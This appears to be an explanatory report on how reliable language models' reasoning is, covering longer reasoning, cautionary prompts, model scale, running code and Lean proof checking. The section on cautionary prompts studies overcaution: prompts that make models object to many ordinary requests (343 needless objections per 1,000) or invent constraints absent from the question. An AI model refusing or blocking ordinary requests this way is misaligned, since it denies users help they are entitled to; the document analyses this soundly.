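Some of the benefit of longer reasoning comes from using more computation. Shojaee and colleagues let standard models make repeated attempts until they had written as much as the reasoning models. On a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, the two kinds of model were then about equally likely to produce at least one right answer. The reasoning models kept an advantage on harder competition problems and medium-sized puzzles. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones.

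Longer reasoning improves accuracy more than it reduces brittleness. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, and asked it to reason step by step. This corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled. But the accuracy lost to the altered text shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4, because reasoning helped almost as much on the clean questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a mistyped word or a clock hand reasons from the wrong starting point.

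### Prompts that make a model more cautious

On questions with a hidden constraint, asking the model to first list what must be true can raise its score without making it any better at telling which constraints apply.

Suppose a model detects 60% of hidden problems and wrongly objects to 10% of ordinary requests. A new prompt makes it object more readily, raising those rates to 85% and 35%. Its score rises by 25 points on a test containing only trick questions. In real use, perhaps 20 requests in 1,000 contain a hidden problem. Over those 1,000 requests, the old prompt leads to 8 missed problems and 98 needless objections, while the new one leads to 3 missed problems and 343 needless objections.

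Even when a test includes both kinds of question, the total score can hide a drop on one of them. Li and colleagues first tried the listing prompt on their broad set of 500 questions and counted how many each model answered correctly ten times out of ten. GPT-5.4 rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout improved only on questions without the constraint, from 28% to 58%. On the questions the prompt was meant to help with, it fell from 67% to 57%.

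GPT-5.4's gain disappeared on the validated pairs, where only one of the 12 planned combinations of model and prompt brought a significant improvement.

The researchers also tried asking models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 still answered nearly all the original questions correctly, but it applied constraints that weren't in the question 31 points more often, a harm that only showed up because the test included twin questions.

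Stating the missing fact worked better for the models that tended to overlook constraints. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover. Other models gained less, partly because they already missed fewer constraints. This has a drawback as a general remedy, because a user who knows which fact the model will overlook has little need for its advice.

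Wu and colleagues reported large gains on a test that contained no ordinary requests. They found that more rigid instructions aren't necessarily better, since an open-ended reminder to check whether the task was feasible helped most. Requiring an explicit verdict before the answer helped least, perhaps because the models wrote a perfunctory verdict and then didn't use it.

A prompt that works can also stop working as people add to it. The interview-coaching product had once told a user to drive to the car wash, but later it recommended walking, so Jo investigated. Over several months, people had added rules to its prompt about style, length and exact numbers. Each rule was reasonable, but nobody had retested the whole prompt.

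### Larger models and more training

Developers often expect brittleness to disappear as models grow. The figures from Romanou and colleagues for two families of open models give only modest support to this. They show the largest drop in score, in points, that each kind of change caused, averaged over six tests:

| Model | Parameters | Typos and other changes to words | Characters added at the edges of the prompt |
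|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Making Llama nearly nine times larger reduced the loss from typos by about two points. Stray characters did less harm to the largest model in each family, but Qwen3's mid-sized model was more sensitive to them than its smallest.

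Reinforcement learning should mainly help with problems that a model already solves some of the time, because when every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. The improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on Humanity's First Exam fits this. The newer model was more consistent, but the share of prompts it failed on every attempt stayed about the same. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish the cause.

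Further training can also teach a model the published questions without fixing the type of error. Shojaee and colleagues compared results from two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier. But the models did worse on them, possibly because they had seen the 2024 problems in training.

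Questions that no developer has seen make a better test. Li and colleagues fixed the wording of their validated pairs before showing them to any model, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their prompts. On Li and colleagues' pairs, GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the constraints like the one in the car wash question, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none. Nobody outside the companies knows which part of the models' training made the difference.

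The best evidence that varied training fixes a type of error comes from the small model trained on random taxi routes, which handled detours that models trained on shortest routes failed on. Developers can do something similar for school arithmetic by generating millions of altered problems from templates. Hidden constraints are harder to cover this way, because somebody has to think of each kind of constraint before a program can generate examples of it.

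### Running code

Many chatbots can write a program, run it and use the result. Running code prevents slips in the calculation, but it doesn't check whether the program calculates the right thing.

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested this with 1,000 pairs of school arithmetic problems. Each pair had an original problem and a version with new names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved them in three ways: by reasoning in writing, by writing a single program, and by writing a program in steps and seeing the result of each step.

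| Method | Original problems | Altered problems | Right on the original only | Right on the altered version only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Program in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Running code didn't make the model more robust. The table is only weak evidence that it made things worse, because the differences between the methods weren't statistically significant. Many of the 1,000 pairs are also versions of the same problem. On one problem about corn and cannoli, both ways of using code failed on nine of 11 altered versions, while written reasoning failed on two. That problem may account for about half of the gap between one program and written reasoning. Its wording is also ambiguous, because Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis" and it's unclear which cannoli count.

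Another problem shows why code can fail to help. Mike has three pen pals, and each sends him two five-page letters a week. He replies in kind and takes six minutes to write a page. He therefore writes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 pages a week, which takes three hours. The method that wrote programs in steps gave six hours all eight times, apparently because it also counted the letters Mike received. The computer's arithmetic was correct, but it was doing the wrong calculation, and seeing the result of each step didn't expose the mistake.

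Code helps much more when the calculation is the difficulty. Kutakh cites an earlier test that put much larger numbers into school problems. Accuracy fell by about 70% with written reasoning and by 14% with programs. The Tower of Hanoi is a similar case, because a correct program can carry out thousands of moves without error. In the GSM-Plus study, however, irrelevant information harmed methods that wrote programs more than it harmed written reasoning.

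### How unreliable reasoning produces reliable mathematics

A proof checker is a stricter kind of outside check. Lean, the best known, is a language for writing mathematical proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. A small, carefully tested program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how many attempts failed first.

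Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find the good proof among hundreds of plausible bad ones. Lean rejects the bad ones automatically.

This works only because Lean almost never accepts a bad proof. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, and let f be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

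p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Right answers before checking | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of them | Accepts 10% | Accepts all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

A checker that catches 90% of mistakes is very useful when most answers are right. When only one answer in a hundred is right, most of the answers it accepts are wrong, and generating more attempts doesn't change that share. Correct answers to famous open problems are similarly rare. A language model that judges its own proofs may be a much weaker checker, because it tends to accept its own mistakes.

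Kelly and colleagues cite recent results from this combination, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis as a special case. Since a checker can only select from what a model produces, these results show that AI can produce correct arguments nobody had found before. They don't show how often a single attempt succeeds, so a model that achieves them could still make frequent mistakes on easy questions.

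People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intended. If someone mistranslates a conjecture, Lean may verify a valid proof of a different statement. This resembles the pen-pal mistake, but in mathematics experts can focus on checking a short statement and leave the long proof to the computer.

### Everyday judgement has no such checker

A program that checked everyday advice would need a precise description of what makes advice good. For the car wash, the description would have to require that the car is there, that the car wash is open and that the car is fit to drive. McCarthy and the Cyc project tried to write down all such conditions, but nobody has finished. Without a complete list, the checker can miss the same condition as the model.

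Many questions also depend on accurate observation. In one of Elorian's examples, a photograph shows people around an aircraft, and the question is whether they are visitors or the crew preparing it. The open access panels show that they are crew. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all answered "visitors" on each of three attempts. Elorian picked the example because the models fail it, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Repeating the question wouldn't help in this case, because all nine answers are wrong, and a program that could detect the error would have to read the picture better than the models do.

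Acting on mistaken advice eventually reveals the mistake, but often too late. Somebody who walks to the car wash discovers on arrival that they needed to bring the car, and a company that follows bad strategic advice may take years to notice. A person can check the advice first, but then the model is no longer working unsupervised, and people often accept wrong answers.

Most practical work can be checked more fully than the question of whether to walk to the car wash, but less fully than a Lean proof. Software tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Checking that the lines on an invoice add up to the total catches many misread numbers, but not a misread address. A booking system can reject a date when a hotel is closed, but it can't detect that the traveller needed a different city.

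How far to trust a model without supervision therefore depends more on what happens to a wrong answer than on how difficult the task looks. A model can safely make thousands of bad attempts at a theorem because Lean rejects them. It can also suggest recipes unsupervised if the worst likely result is a bad dinner. Paying bills or giving medical advice requires more care, even if each decision looks easy, because some mistakes pass every automatic check and are hard to undo.

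Since the best models' remaining mistakes tend to recur on the same prompts, testing before use can find many of them. A company can test a model on routine cases from its own work, using the full prompt it plans to use, and include near-identical versions in which the usual exception doesn't apply. If the model fails one of these cases every time, the company can add a rule for that case or send it to a person. The model may still fail on cases that nobody thought to test.
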